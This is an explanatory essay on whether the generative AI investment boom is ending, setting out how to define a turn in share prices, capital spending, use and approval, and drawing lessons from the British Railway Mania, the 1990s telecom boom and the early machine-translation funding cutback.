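# Is the AI boom ending? How technology bubbles turn, and how to read investment, use and public backlash

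## What counts as a boom, a bubble and a turn

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code and other material on request. The boom began in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a public chatbot. By late 2025 about 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week, twice as many as that February, according to OpenAI's chief executive, cited in The Economist's *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment*. *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) cites estimates that the world spent $153 billion on AI infrastructure in 2024 and $318 billion in 2025. It also cites a projection that five hyperscalers (the companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, that build the largest data centers) would spend $602 billion on long-lived assets in 2026, about three-quarters of it for AI. OpenAI's annualized revenue (its latest month's revenue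 times twelve) had reached only about $20 billion by the end of 2025. In October 2026 the research firm Gartner (2026) described AI investment as strong but its value to firms as uneven, and investors sold off AI shares that autumn.

A boom is a rapid rise in investment, prices and attention around a technology, whether or not later earnings justify it. A bubble is a boom in which prices or investment rise far above what the assets can plausibly earn. People can see a boom while it is happening, but they can't directly see whether it is a bubble, because that depends on earnings that haven't arrived yet. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) separates a financial bubble, in which investors bid up shares in the hope of further gains, from a bubble in the real economy, in which companies build far more capacity than anyone currently needs. The two usually occur together, as they did with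 the railroads and the dot-com companies.

A turn is the point after which a chosen measure falls and does not recover within a stated period. If the measure instead goes on to a new high, the signal was a false alarm. Knowing that a bubble exists does little to help date its turn. Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, warned of "irrational exuberance" in 1996, and Goswami judges the diagnosis broadly correct. But the Nasdaq, a US share index heavy with technology companies, kept rising until March 2000, then lost 78 percent over two and a half years.

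### Four measures that can turn separately

Share prices, capital spending (money spent on long-lived assets, here mostly data centers and chips), use and public approval all rise in a typical boom. Different people decide each one, although people talk about them as one thing because they rise together. Investors set share prices from day to day, executives commit capital years ahead, users decide whether to use the products, and public approval also depends on many people who neither own the shares nor use the products.

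EconoFact describes several possible endings for the AI boom, and they differ mainly in which of these measures falls. In "dashed expectations", the technology disappoints for years, and investment and share prices collapse together. In a profitability bust, the technology works and its customers prosper, but competition keeps the builders from earning enough to pay for what they built. Shares and spending would fall while use kept growing. A shakeout could also come in the middle of a boom that otherwise continues, leaving a few big winners and many failed companies. A famous AI company could go bankrupt in any of these cases, so its bankruptcy alone would be weak evidence of which one was happening.

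The claim that a bubble has burst is neither true nor false until someone specifies a measure, a threshold and a period. Without these, people can disagree even when they look at the same data. In 2024, The Economist's article *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* reported that the shares of Western firms driving AI had fallen 10 percent from their peak a month earlier. Census Bureau data put the proportion of American companies using AI to produce goods and services at 5.1 percent, down from 5.4 percent earlier that year. The bubble had burst if a 10 percent fall lasting one month is enough, but not if the fall must reach 20 percent and last a year. Infrastructure spending doubled in 2025, and by December EconoFact found the share prices of the seven largest technology firms far ahead of the rest of the market.

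Here is one usable definition of a turn for each measure.

| Measure | What to count | Size of the fall | How long it must last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | The closing value of a fixed, named basket of AI shares | At least 20 percent below the peak | No new high within 12 months of crossing that line |
| Capital spending | The combined spending of the same named hyperscalers over four quarters | At least 10 percent below the highest four-quarter total | Still below that total a year later |
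| Use | The percentage of people, or of firms, who report using AI in one survey with an unchanged question | At least a tenth below the peak | No return to the peak within 12 months |
| Public approval | The percentage of adults with a favorable view of AI, in one pollster's unchanged question | At least 5 points below the high | No return to the high in later rounds over the next 12 months |

The thresholds are conventions, and others could be defended. Lower thresholds and shorter periods catch a turn earlier but raise more false alarms. The most important thing is to set both before looking at the data.

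The financial press usually calls a fall of 20 percent or more in share prices a bear market. Volatile technology shares fall that far fairly often, so the twelve-month condition is the main test of whether a fall counts as a turn. The condition's drawback is that the sell-off of autumn 2026, however deep, could not count as a turn before autumn 2027, so anyone who announces one sooner is making a forecast.

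Slower growth in capital spending doesn't count as a turn. According to Goldman Sachs, as cited by Goswami, analysts expected hyperscaler spending to grow by roughly 20 percent in both 2024 and 2025, but it grew by more than 50 percent each year. A drop from 50 percent growth to 20 percent would shock chip suppliers that had planned for more, but spending would still be at a record high.

Traffic to generative AI websites dipped between May and September 2023. Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?* summarizes a study by Mora-López, Lopez-Lopez and Rivera-Hernaez, who suspect that university holidays may have contributed. Measuring use over twelve months helps avoid mistaking a seasonal dip for a turn, because the period includes the return to class. The drop in the 2024 census figures, from 5.4 to 5.1 percent, would be too small to meet the test, since it is only about a twentieth of the peak.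 Use by individuals and use by firms also need to be counted separately. The Economist article that reported the doubling of ChatGPT's audience also described many bosses as disillusioned with slow progress inside their companies.

The five-point threshold for a drop in approval allows for sampling error. A random poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points either way, and the difference between two such polls has a margin of about four and a half, so a smaller drop may be noise. Low approval alone does not show a turn, because the public may never have liked the technology much.

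### Credit, crashes and what comes after

Several models describe how booms unfold, and each covers only some of the four measures. The model economists use most often focuses on credit. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger set it out in *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* (1978), building on work by the economist Hyman Minsky.

The sequence starts with a displacement, an event such as an invention, a war or a change in the law that opens a new way to make a profit. In the boom that follows, investors borrow to buy in. Their purchases push up the prices of the same assets that secure the loans, so lenders feel safe and lend more. Euphoria begins when people buy mainly because they expect to resell at a higher price. Then some insiders take their profits, prices stall, and borrowers who had counted on rising prices struggle to pay. Kindleberger called this period distress. It can last for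 weeks or years, and it sometimes passes. If it doesn't, a bankruptcy or an exposed fraud makes investors rush to sell, and the panic lasts until prices fall low enough to attract buyers again, the authorities halt trading, or a central bank lends freely.

Minsky explained why good years make a financial system more fragile. He sorted borrowers by how they pay their debts. "Hedge" borrowers can cover interest and principal out of income. "Speculative" borrowers can cover the interest but have to refinance the principal. "Ponzi" borrowers can't cover even the interest, and survive only by borrowing more or selling assets at a rising price. While times are good, caution looks like a waste of money, and the mix of borrowers shifts toward Ponzi finance. Eventually a modest rise in interest rates or one missed revenue target does damage that it would not have done a few years earlier.

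ChatGPT's release is an obvious displacement. How well the rest of the sequence fits depends on who is borrowing. Goswami notes that the biggest spenders have paid for their data centers largely with money from older, profitable businesses, while OpenAI and its rival Anthropic depend on outside capital. The stages are hard to label until afterward, since a stall in prices looks the same whether a panic or a new high comes next. The sequence also doesn't cover whether people use or approve of the technology.

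The economist Carlota Perez gives use a bigger place. Her *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) divides each technological revolution into two long periods with a crash between them. In the installation period, financiers pour money into the new technology and its infrastructure. This period leads to what Perez calls frenzy, when financial capital (money looking for quick gains) becomes detached from production capital (the businesses that make and sell things). The crash ends the frenzy. In the deployment period, production capital takes control, laws and habits adapt, and the technology spreads through the whole economy on infrastructure that the speculators paid for. Goswami's example is the American fiber-optic network of the 1990s, most of which sat unused at the peak and which remained after its owners went bankrupt. On this view, share prices turn midway through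 a technological revolution, and most of the growth in use comes afterward.

Goswami thinks Perez's framework fits the infrastructure pattern "precisely". That seems too strong, because the framework doesn't settle which revolution AI belongs to. If AI is a new revolution, the present boom looks like installation and a crash lies ahead. If AI is a late product of the computer revolution, which Perez dates from the microprocessor of 1971, then the dot-com collapse was the crash between installation and deployment, and today's boom is part of deployment, when she would not expect another frenzy of the same kind. Perez also worked from only five revolutions, which is enough to suggest a pattern but far too few to say how many years any stage should last.

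### Promises that attract money and then bind

Sociologists of technology have studied how claims about the future get people to act. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that expectations matter most before a product reaches the market, when investment has to continue even though nobody has yet shown that the product is useful. Scholars in this field call expectations "performative". Nerlich (2017) explains that when people portray a future in a certain way, they prompt actions in the present, such as investments, that help bring that future about.

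In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) mainly argues that promises turn into requirements. Borup and Konrad (2004) describe the steps in *Expectations in nanotechnology and in energy*. Someone offers a vague picture of a possible world, and others work out which specific functions the technology would need. Those functions justify a "protected space", which is a funded project with some shelter from ordinary tests of profit. The project's results then lead to new promises. Over many rounds, the gap between promise and delivery may shrink, though Borup and Konrad warn that it doesn't always.

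Once a promise has become a requirement, it is hard for a company to back out. Goswami describes the hyperscalers' position as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leads to a worse result for all of them. Each company loses money if it overspends on AI but could lose its whole business if it falls behind, so it spends heavily whatever the others do. It may keep building for some time after its own managers have started to doubt the promise, so capital spending can turn later than opinion does.

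Borup and Konrad also describe how expectations that have gained strength for years can more or less suddenly lose their power to "drive and coordinate actors". The expectations may later grow again, in the same or a revised form, and a field can go through several collapses, as AI did in the funding droughts known as AI winters. In *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, Shi and Herniman (2023) draw on Konrad's later work to list triggers for a collapse: project results that contradict the promise, a rival technology and moves in the financial markets.

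Shi and Herniman report that Alkemade and Suurs coded several thousand public statements of expectation about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008, and found signs of hype and disappointment in all three biofuel technologies they followed. This is decent evidence that such swings happen, but it doesn't show how often technologies recover from them, a question on which a popular business model includes a definite claim.

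### The hype cycle and its record

Gartner, a technology advisory firm, first published its hype cycle in 1995. It is a single curve over time, with five phases. An innovation trigger, such as a breakthrough or a product launch, attracts attention. At the peak of inflated expectations, there is more hype than proof. In the trough of disillusionment, the excitement wears off and early adopters report poor performance and low returns. On the slope of enlightenment, people learn what the technology is good for, and on the plateau of productivity, it enters mainstream use.

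Every year Gartner's analysts place dozens of technologies on this curve. In August they said generative AI was "over the Peak of Inflated Expectations" (Gartner, 2024). A year later they placed it in the trough (BigDATAwire, 2025). BigDATAwire also reported Gartner's finding that only 43 percent of organizations considered their data ready for AI.

Gartner's hype curve and the adoption curve measure different things. Economists have long plotted the spread of an innovation as an S-curve, in which the number of adopters is small at first, then grows quickly, then levels off. The hype curve plots expectations, or sometimes visibility, and Shi and Herniman point out that Gartner has never specified which. They also place most of the hype curve before adoption takes off. A trough on Gartner's chart is therefore not a turn in use, because use may still be small and about to grow.

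Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, were among the first to check the placements. They reviewed Gartner's reports on the energy and utility sector from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. For three of these (tidal power, photovoltaic generation and a way of turning coal into gas before burning it), they compared the reports with counts of news articles and internet searches. They concluded that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach" and proposed that Gartner adopt an explicit mathematical model so that others could reproduce its judgments. This was a small test, limited to three technologies in one sector. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, ran a broader one by searching Gartner's own technology databases for hype cycles, and also found "incongruences". They still accepted the idea of hype but were much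 less sure that it follows the cycle Gartner describes.

Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, studied Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016 for *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). In a passage that the blog Velcro City reproduces, he concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle". The Economist extended his work in its 2024 article and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through despondency to widespread use. It also estimated that roughly six in ten of the technologies that fall into the trough do not recover.

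By these two estimates, twenty of every hundred technologies complete the cycle, and four in ten of those that fall into the trough climb out. If the twenty are the ones that climb out, then fifty fell in, thirty of them stayed there, and the other fifty never had a trough. Cloud computing is The Economist's example of a technology that rose in a fairly straight line, and 3D printers for the home are one of its examples of a technology that sank and hasn't come back.

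Someone asked years later to name technologies that went through a period of disappointment would think of the twenty still in use and forget the thirty that failed. Every case they recalled would have ended in recovery, so recovery would seem inevitable. Mullany blames this sort of biased memory for the model's appeal. Gartner's charts add to the bias because failed technologies drop out of them. David Gerard, a critic of the model, notes that some technologies vanish from later editions, while the smartphone first appeared in 2006 already on the slope of enlightenment, with no recorded peak.

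The six-in-ten figure also needs care. It probably overstates the true failure rate, because technologies that entered the trough recently have had little time to climb out. The Economist counts AI, for example, among the technologies that went through hype and despair for decades without reaching the final stage, and research interest in it was falling as late as 2020. A typical technology in the trough is also not much like a product with 800 million weekly users.

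Mora-López and his colleagues tested the model on generative AI, using data on venture capital investment, startup formation, website traffic, Google searches and media coverage. They found fluctuating media attention, strong growth overall, and no trough. This is evidence against reading Gartner's label as a fall in interest or use. It is much weaker evidence on whether there is a bubble, because venture investment rises before the turn in both a sound boom and a bubble.

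Gartner's own figures for 2026 are hard to fit on a single curve. Only 17 percent of organizations had deployed AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, but more than 60 percent expected to do so within two years. Gartner also expected companies to cancel more than 40 percent of their agent projects by the end of 2027. Both forecasts could come true, with use rising steeply even as companies abandon many projects and managers are disappointed.

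## How the railway and telecom booms ended

The dot-com boom of the late 1990s is probably the most common comparison for AI, according to Tech Brew's *What history tells us about an AI bubble* (2025). Britain's railway bubble of the 1840s also comes up "over and over again", according to Harford's *Are bubbles good, actually?* (2025). In both booms, investors paid for physical networks before anyone knew how much traffic those networks would carry, much as AI companies are now doing with data centers. Both also left good records of prices, construction and use, which show what fell first and how long everything else took to follow. They are not evidence of how likely a boom is to crash, since they are famous because they crashed.

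### The Railway Mania, 1843 to 1850

Britain's first modern passenger railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester in 1830, and by 1843 the country had about 2,000 miles of line. The economy was then coming out of a depression, and good harvests and low interest rates left people with money to invest. Railway companies needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, so the mileage Parliament authorized each year is a fair measure of enthusiasm for new lines. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) gives 91 miles for 1843, 805 for 1844, 2,700 for 1845 and 4,538 for 1846. *Democratising Speculation*, the railway chapter of *Boom and Bust* (Quinn and Turner, 2020), attributes the start of the boom to a Railway Act, which signaled that railways could be very profitable.

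Demand was growing too. Between 1843 and 1846, the ten largest railways increased their passenger receipts by 41 percent and their goods receipts by 42 percent while adding only 25 percent more line, according to Campbell's *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (2012). They also paid higher dividends every year.

Railway shares peaked on August 8, 1845 and stayed close to the peak for two months. Then the potato blight arrived, the grain harvest failed, and the Bank of England raised its interest rate from 2.5 to 3.5 percent. By the end of November, the share index in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) had fallen 18 percent, so someone waiting for a 20 percent fall would still have had no signal. Shares in the established railways then held roughly steady through 1846 and began their long slide only in January 1847.

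Most of the new companies let investors pay for shares in installments. A buyer paid a small deposit and promised the rest, which the company would "call" as construction went on. At the end of 1845, investors in 186 new railways on the London market had promised £158 million and paid £15.6 million. *Bubbles and Leverage* (Campbell, 2010) calculates that the £15.6 million was enough to build about 18 of the 186.

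Installments made the boom feel much more profitable than it was. On a £50 share with a £5 deposit, a £5 rise doubles the buyer's money. In 1845 people who subscribed to a new railway and sold on its first day of trading gained about 107 percent on average. Campbell estimates that they would have gained between 3 and 7 percent if they had paid in full at the start. A later version of this work, *Deriving the railway mania* (Campbell, 2013), argues that installments enlarged the boom in new companies because a small deposit bought a large stake. This magnified investors' returns and let many schemes raise money at once.

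Between 1846 and 1848, railway shareholders had to pay calls, the instalments still owed on their shares. Campbell looked at 971 calls and found that a company's shares fell by an average of 9.7 percent, relative to railway shares in general, in the week of a call. The most likely reason is that shareholders short of cash sold some shares to pay the calls on others. Over five weeks the average fall was only 4.7 percent, so part of the pressure passed quickly, but so many companies were making calls that another was nearly always coming.

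Meanwhile, construction was still speeding up. Railway investment rose from £13.1 million in 1845 to £30 million in 1846 and £43.9 million in 1847, when it reached 7.3 percent of GDP. A company usually needed about a year after Parliament's approval to start work and several more to finish. A severe financial panic in the autumn of 1847 barely slowed the spending. By then, Odlyzko explains, shareholders had put so much into half-built lines that finishing them for a small return looked better than abandoning them for nothing. In October 1848, several leading railways announced that they would drop much of their planned construction. By 1852, companies had built about 60 percent of the authorized mileage.

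Dividends also kept rising long after share prices had started to fall. The established railways paid 4.4 percent a year at the start of 1843 on the money shareholders had put in, 7.3 percent in July 1847, and 2.9 percent by the end of 1850. Railway accounting caused part of the delay. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) gives a simplified example. Suppose a profitable railway with 100 miles of line was building 200 more. Once 250 miles were open, it counted the revenue from all 250, but it paid dividends only on the capital for 150, because shareholders in a new branch usually got nothing until the whole branch had opened. When the last stretch opened, the profits had to cover dividends on the capital for all 300 miles.

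Early in 1849 shareholders learned that George Hudson, the "Railway King" who ran several of the largest companies, had falsified accounts and stolen from them. Odlyzko argues that overbuilding caused the poor returns and that fraud only hid them for a while, although many people blamed the whole disaster on fraud. The numbers in his longer paper support this. Promoters officially projected profits of about 7 percent a year. Construction cost about 50 percent more than planned, revenue was 30 to 40 percent lower than projected, and running costs took about half of revenue instead of the expected 40 percent.

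None of these errors seems large enough to ruin a railway investment alone, but their effects multiply. For every £100 of planned construction, a £7 profit requires £11.67 of revenue, because running costs are £4.67. If revenue is 35 percent lower, it is £7.58, and running costs of half that leave a profit of £3.79. With construction costing £150 instead of £100, the return is about 2.5 percent, less than the roughly 3 percent that investors could get from government bonds.

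People kept using the railways, and total revenue rose every year, from £6.1 million in 1845 to £12.7 million in 1850. But the network grew faster than its traffic, and revenue per mile fell by 27 percent between 1845 and 1848. Revenue per mile didn't pass its 1845 level again until 1856.

| Measure | What happened | Time after the share-price peak |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices | Peaked in August 1845 and hit bottom in April 1850, down 66 percent | |
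| New finance | Applications for new lines peaked in November 1845; new mileage authorized fell 70 percent between 1846 and 1847 | About 4 months |
| Construction | Peaked in 1847 and fell 25 percent in 1848 | About 2 years |
| Dividends | Peaked in July 1847 | Almost 2 years |
| Use | Total traffic revenue kept growing | No turn |

Historians disagree about whether investors could have foreseen the poor returns. Odlyzko thinks they had enough information to do so by mid-1846. In October 1846 the science writer Dionysius Lardner published a widely read survey of the industry that explained why railways as a whole would earn very little, but investors ignored it.

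Campbell thinks the investors were shortsighted but still rational. He compared the dividend yields of railways and 22 other large companies (the yield is the dividend as a percentage of the share price) in each of 417 weeks. Yields alone suggest that railways were overpriced in 80 of those weeks. When he allowed for dividend growth over the following two years, none of the weeks appeared overpriced, but when he allowed for six years of growth, 41 did. The test uses the dividends that companies later paid as a stand-in for what investors expected, so it doesn't show that investors had good reasons for their expectations. It does show that shares at the peak looked reasonably priced if one considered only the next two years of dividend growth.

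### The telecom boom, 1995 to 2002

The Nasdaq index rose from about 750 at the start of 1995 to a close of 5,049 on March 10, 2000, nearly four times its level when Greenspan gave his 1996 warning. By October 9, 2002, it had fallen to 1,114. Much of the money that people lost had gone into internet companies with hardly any assets. Telecom companies, by contrast, were building networks. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened the American market to more competition, and new carriers raced old ones to lay fiber, the glass cable that carries data as pulses of light. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. It argues that neither can be understood without the changes in technology and regulation, which made forecasts highly uncertain and, in the end, very inaccurate.

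The most influential forecast was that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days or, in another version, every three months. In 2000 James Crowe, the head of the carrier Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months, and offered this as proof that the supply of fiber could not meet demand. Odlyzko found in *Internet growth* that traffic on the main American links had been roughly doubling once a year, except for a short time in 1995 and 1996 when it grew at the faster rate.

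Traffic that doubles every 100 days soon far outgrows traffic that doubles every year. Monthly traffic on the main American links rose from about 1,500 terabytes at the end of 1996 to between 20,000 and 35,000 at the end of 2000, or 13 to 23 times as much. If it had doubled every 100 days, it would have reached about 25,000 times its 1996 level.

Anyone could have done this kind of check during the boom. Odlyzko started with the 15 terabytes a month that the American links carried at the end of 1994 and doubled it every three months for six years. The result, divided among 500 million internet users, was 1.5 million bits a second for each of them, day and night. Most users had modems that sent at most 28,000 bits a second, and were typically online for less than an hour a day.

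The claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days seems to have started as a claim about how fast one company, UUNET, was adding capacity. UUNET was a large internet carrier that belonged to WorldCom. Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic*, a post to a mailing list of network engineers, traced one route by which the claim spread. In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce published a paper that attributed the traffic estimate to UUNET. The department had taken it from another company's paper, which attributed it to a UUNET executive, Mike O'Dell. In a follow-up post, Odlyzko (2010) explained that O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore had mostly been talking about UUNET's capacity.

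If capacity outgrows traffic for long enough, most of the capacity ends up idle. On the Swiss academic network's link to the United States, for example, traffic grew 88 percent a year between May 1996 and February 2001, while capacity grew 165 percent a year. At those rates, traffic multiplied by about 20 and capacity by about 100. Odlyzko points out that some slack is useful, because people want quick responses more than full cables. But carriers had borrowed to build their cables, assuming that traffic would fill them.

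When share prices fell in 2000, cash and credit dried up. When InternetNews published *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?*, telecom companies had $650 billion of debt and had already defaulted on $14 billion of bonds that year. Carriers cut their orders sharply in 2001. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel were hurt both by the lost sales and by the loans they had made to customers to buy their products.

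WorldCom lasted longer than most of the weak companies, partly by cheating. It recorded ordinary running costs as capital spending, which spread their effect on profits over several years. It admitted this in June 2002 and on July 21 filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. In both booms, the scandal came long after prices had started falling. WorldCom was exposed 27 months after the Nasdaq peaked, and Hudson three and a half years after railway shares did.

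Estimates of how much fiber the telecom boom wasted are less certain than most retellings suggest. Two analysts quoted in Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* thought it was misleading to say, as many did at the time, that carriers were using just 3 percent of their capacity. That figure ignored the capacity that networks reserve for breakdowns, which one of them put at about 40 percent, and it averaged busy hours with quiet ones. They also noted that normal use in the late 1980s had been about 15 percent. By that standard, carriers had about five times the capacity they needed, and traffic that doubled every year would have absorbed the surplus in a little over two years if nobody had added more.

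Other work makes the surplus look smaller still. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* shows that carriers often swapped or leased fiber, so two companies could count the same route as part of their networks. After removing this double counting, the study finds no evidence that carriers physically built too much. A study by the consultancy TeleChoice, reported in eWeek's *Study Fiber Glut Running Out Fast*, called the glut largely a myth and found that 63 percent of the routes between major cities were at or near capacity. That study deserves some suspicion, because carriers took part in it and had reason to want investors to believe its result. But it could be right about the cables then in operation even if carriers had also buried a great deal of "dark" fiber that they never connected.

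Broadband, online video and cloud computing eventually filled much of the network, though its first owners had lost it by then. Verizon eventually acquired WorldCom's network. But many miles of cable from the 1990s have never carried any data, even as companies lay new fiber elsewhere, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine.

| Measure | What happened | Time after the share-price peak |
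|---|---|---|
| Share prices | The Nasdaq peaked in March 2000 and hit bottom in October 2002, down 78 percent | |
| New finance | Cash and credit dried up during 2000 and 2001 | Within about a year |
| Construction | Carriers cut their spending sharply from 2001 | About a year |
| Large failures | WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July 2002 | 28 months |
| Use | Internet traffic kept growing fast | No turn |

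In both booms share prices fell first, new financing fell next, and use kept growing. The biggest difference was in construction, which kept growing for two years after railway shares peaked but fell within about a year of the peak in telecom shares, probably because railway investors had committed their money more firmly. Railway shareholders had paid a tenth of the share price and agreed to pay the rest later, and companies could sue them or seize their shares if they didn't. Telecom carriers needed new loans to keep building. In an AI downturn, companies that depend on new loans would probably stop building well before companies that pay for data centers out of profits.

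### The case for good bubbles

By 1855, Odlyzko recounts, The Economist regarded Britain's railways as an honor to the country's engineers but concluded that "commercially, they are great failures". Some people now see this as a good deal, because investors lose their money but the public keeps a network that nobody would have paid for without the mania. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, has made a similar argument about AI by distinguishing industrial bubbles from purely financial ones.

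Harford explains a respectable theory behind this. Competitors copy good ideas quickly, so customers get most of the benefit. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American companies kept only 3.7 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Sensible investors who expect so small a share will build too little, and a mania makes up the difference. If AI follows this pattern, society could benefit greatly even as AI's shareholders lose heavily.

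The argument works best if the people who lose money chose the risk and could afford it. Railway shareholders did badly. Someone who bought the established railways in January 1843, before the boom, and held them to the end of 1850 gained about 7 percent in eight years, including dividends, while other large companies returned about 57 percent. Charlotte Brontë's shares in one of Hudson's railways, which had started at £50 and risen to £120, were worth £20 at the end of 1849. Holders of bonds and preference shares, whom the companies had to pay first, almost always did well.

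Campbell and Turner examined two lists of people who had pledged capital to the new railways. Clergymen and women, whom most popular accounts portray as innocent victims, pledged 1.2 percent of the capital. Merchants pledged 30.7 percent, and the top 1 percent of investors pledged 31.3 percent. This suggests that most of the money came from people who knew about business. But the lists record only the original subscribers, who could later sell, and one list omitted anyone who had pledged less than £2,000. Smaller investors may have bought near the peak without appearing in either list.

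Losses also spread when investors have borrowed. William Quinn told Harford that a bubble does limited damage if banks stay out of it, as they mostly did in the 1840s. In America, banks did get involved. Railway companies there laid some 30,000 miles of track between 1865 and 1873, as recounted in The Daily Star's *There's no such thing as a 'good' bubble*. Then Jay Cooke & Company, a bank that had lent heavily to railways, failed. The depression that followed lasted for the rest of the decade, and people who had never owned a railway share lost their jobs.

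The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts* contrasts this slump with the electronics bubble of the 1960s, which hardly affected the wider economy when it burst. It lists the type of capital and who bears the losses among the main reasons some busts do more damage than others. By those criteria, the telecom boom, with its $650 billion of debt, was riskier for bystanders than the Railway Mania, even though Odlyzko estimates that the railways cost more than ten times as much relative to the size of the economy.

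Even a network that survives may be a poor use of the money. Quinn and Turner think the Railway Mania built a national network far too wastefully to be called useful. Rival companies laid duplicate lines between the same towns. Quinn says the poor layout still causes problems, and contrasts it with the central planning used in much of Europe. Odlyzko (2016) argues that central planners would probably have built something even less efficient, because hardly anyone in the 1840s understood how railways would affect the economy.

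Both may be right, since a planned network is only one alternative to the mania. Private companies might also have built the better lines more slowly. That seems quite plausible, because towns kept asking for railways long after the crash, and the network about quadrupled in length between 1849 and the early 1920s. If most of the useful lines would have been built anyway, the mania brought them forward by some years. Having them earlier was worth something, and Odlyzko thinks it is easy to argue that the mania benefited the British economy as a whole. But it was worth much less than the full value of the railways, which defenders of bubbles tend to count.

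During the telecom boom, American carriers spent about $100 billion on long-distance fiber, while most households still connected through slow modems over telephone wires. Odlyzko cites 2010 estimates that connecting practically every American home and business to fiber would cost $200 billion to $400 billion. By those estimates, the long-distance money could have paid for a quarter to a half of the connections, which would have eased the real bottleneck and given people a reason to use the long-distance cables. Customers might not have paid enough for these connections in 2000, but investors hardly considered the question while they believed that traffic was doubling every 100 days.

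The "good bubble" argument also depends on how long the assets last. Track beds and tunnels outlive the companies that build them. Buried fiber can last for decades, and its owners can multiply its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. But a large share of AI spending goes to chips, which lose much of their value within a few years. The London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *AI's double bubble trouble* notes that it is an open question whether this boom will leave behind anything like the earlier networks. The closest match to track or fiber is the buildings, power lines and cooling systems, which should last much longer than the chips.

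Long-lived assets can still become obsolete. Canals were at least as durable as railways, but EconoFact points out that railways made many of them redundant within decades. Short-lived assets also have one advantage in a crash. Unused fiber could hold down prices for years because it didn't wear out, whereas a surplus of chips would shrink as they aged. An AI bust might therefore end sooner than the telecom bust and leave less infrastructure behind.

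### Choosing comparisons fairly

All three historians whom Tech Brew consulted in 2025 agreed that AI was in a major bubble. Their agreement deserves weight, but people who study bubbles spend most of their time on booms that burst. Someone arguing the opposite could cite Britain's earlier railway boom, in the 1830s, which was comparable to about $2 trillion of spending in the United States of 2010, according to *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010). It was wildly speculative, with promoters proposing trains driven by sails and even by rockets. Share prices collapsed, but investors who held on made money after the lines opened and traffic came.

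Investors in 1845 naturally compared the new railway boom with the one in the 1830s, and the comparison helped to ruin some of them. Skeptics had wrongly called the 1830s railways a disaster, which gave investors an excuse to ignore them the second time. Even when prices began to fall, many shareholders blamed the pressure of calls, the further payments due on their shares, and expected a rebound as soon as construction stopped. They were relying on a single precedent, and the second boom was about twice as large and had started with lower projected profits.

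The best protection is to choose cases by a rule that ignores how they ended. One such rule would include every new technology whose shares at least doubled within three years, or on which yearly investment passed 1 percent of GDP. As with the thresholds for a turn, the exact numbers matter less than choosing them in advance. A search like this turns up cases that people rarely mention, such as the British bicycle mania of 1895 to 1900. *Technological Revolutions and Speculative Finance* (Quinn, 2016) reports that cycle shares rose by more than 200 percent and then fell by more than 75 percent, and finds that the episode supports Perez's account of how speculation accompanies technological revolutions. The search also has to cover technologies that attracted a lot of money and never had a crash, or every case on the list will end in one.

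Thompson (2026), a journalist who had found the bubble story convincing, became less sure of it in early 2026 because AI revenue was surging along with AI spending. In earlier build-outs, he argued, revenue had arrived too late. This is a fair objection to the telecom comparison, since carriers built for traffic that didn't exist yet. It is weaker against the railway comparison, because railway revenue was also growing quickly in 1845 and kept growing throughout the crash, while revenue per mile fell by more than a quarter. The closest equivalent for AI would be revenue per dollar of data centers and chips, which can fall even while total revenue reaches record highs.

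## How earlier AI booms ended

AI's earlier booms ended because the people paying for the technology stopped believing it would work. Railways and the internet, by contrast, kept gaining customers while their investors lost money. Most histories describe two AI winters, one in the mid-1970s and another that began around 1987. Share prices had little to do with the 1970s winter, since most of the money came from a few government agencies.

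### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In the 1950s American government agencies began paying researchers to build programs that would translate Russian scientific papers into English. In April 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the agencies on this work. According to ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), the government had by then spent $19.8 million on machine translation and related research. The Department of Defense provided $11.9 million, the National Science Foundation $6.6 million and the CIA $1.3 million.

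The translation programs still needed human help. After eight years of work, a project at Georgetown University needed people to correct its output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human ones. In one test, people who read uncorrected machine translations of physics papers were 21 percent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. Correcting the output narrowed the comprehension gap to 13 percent. But an Air Force unit that corrected machine translations spent $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while outside translators charged $33.

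The committee also doubted that anyone needed machine translation. About 500 translators had registered for work with the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. Early demonstrations had made the technology look much closer to ready than it was. In 1954, Georgetown and IBM demonstrated a program on simple, selected sentences. Its output was more readable than the translations four newer systems produced a decade later from an ordinary article on space biology.

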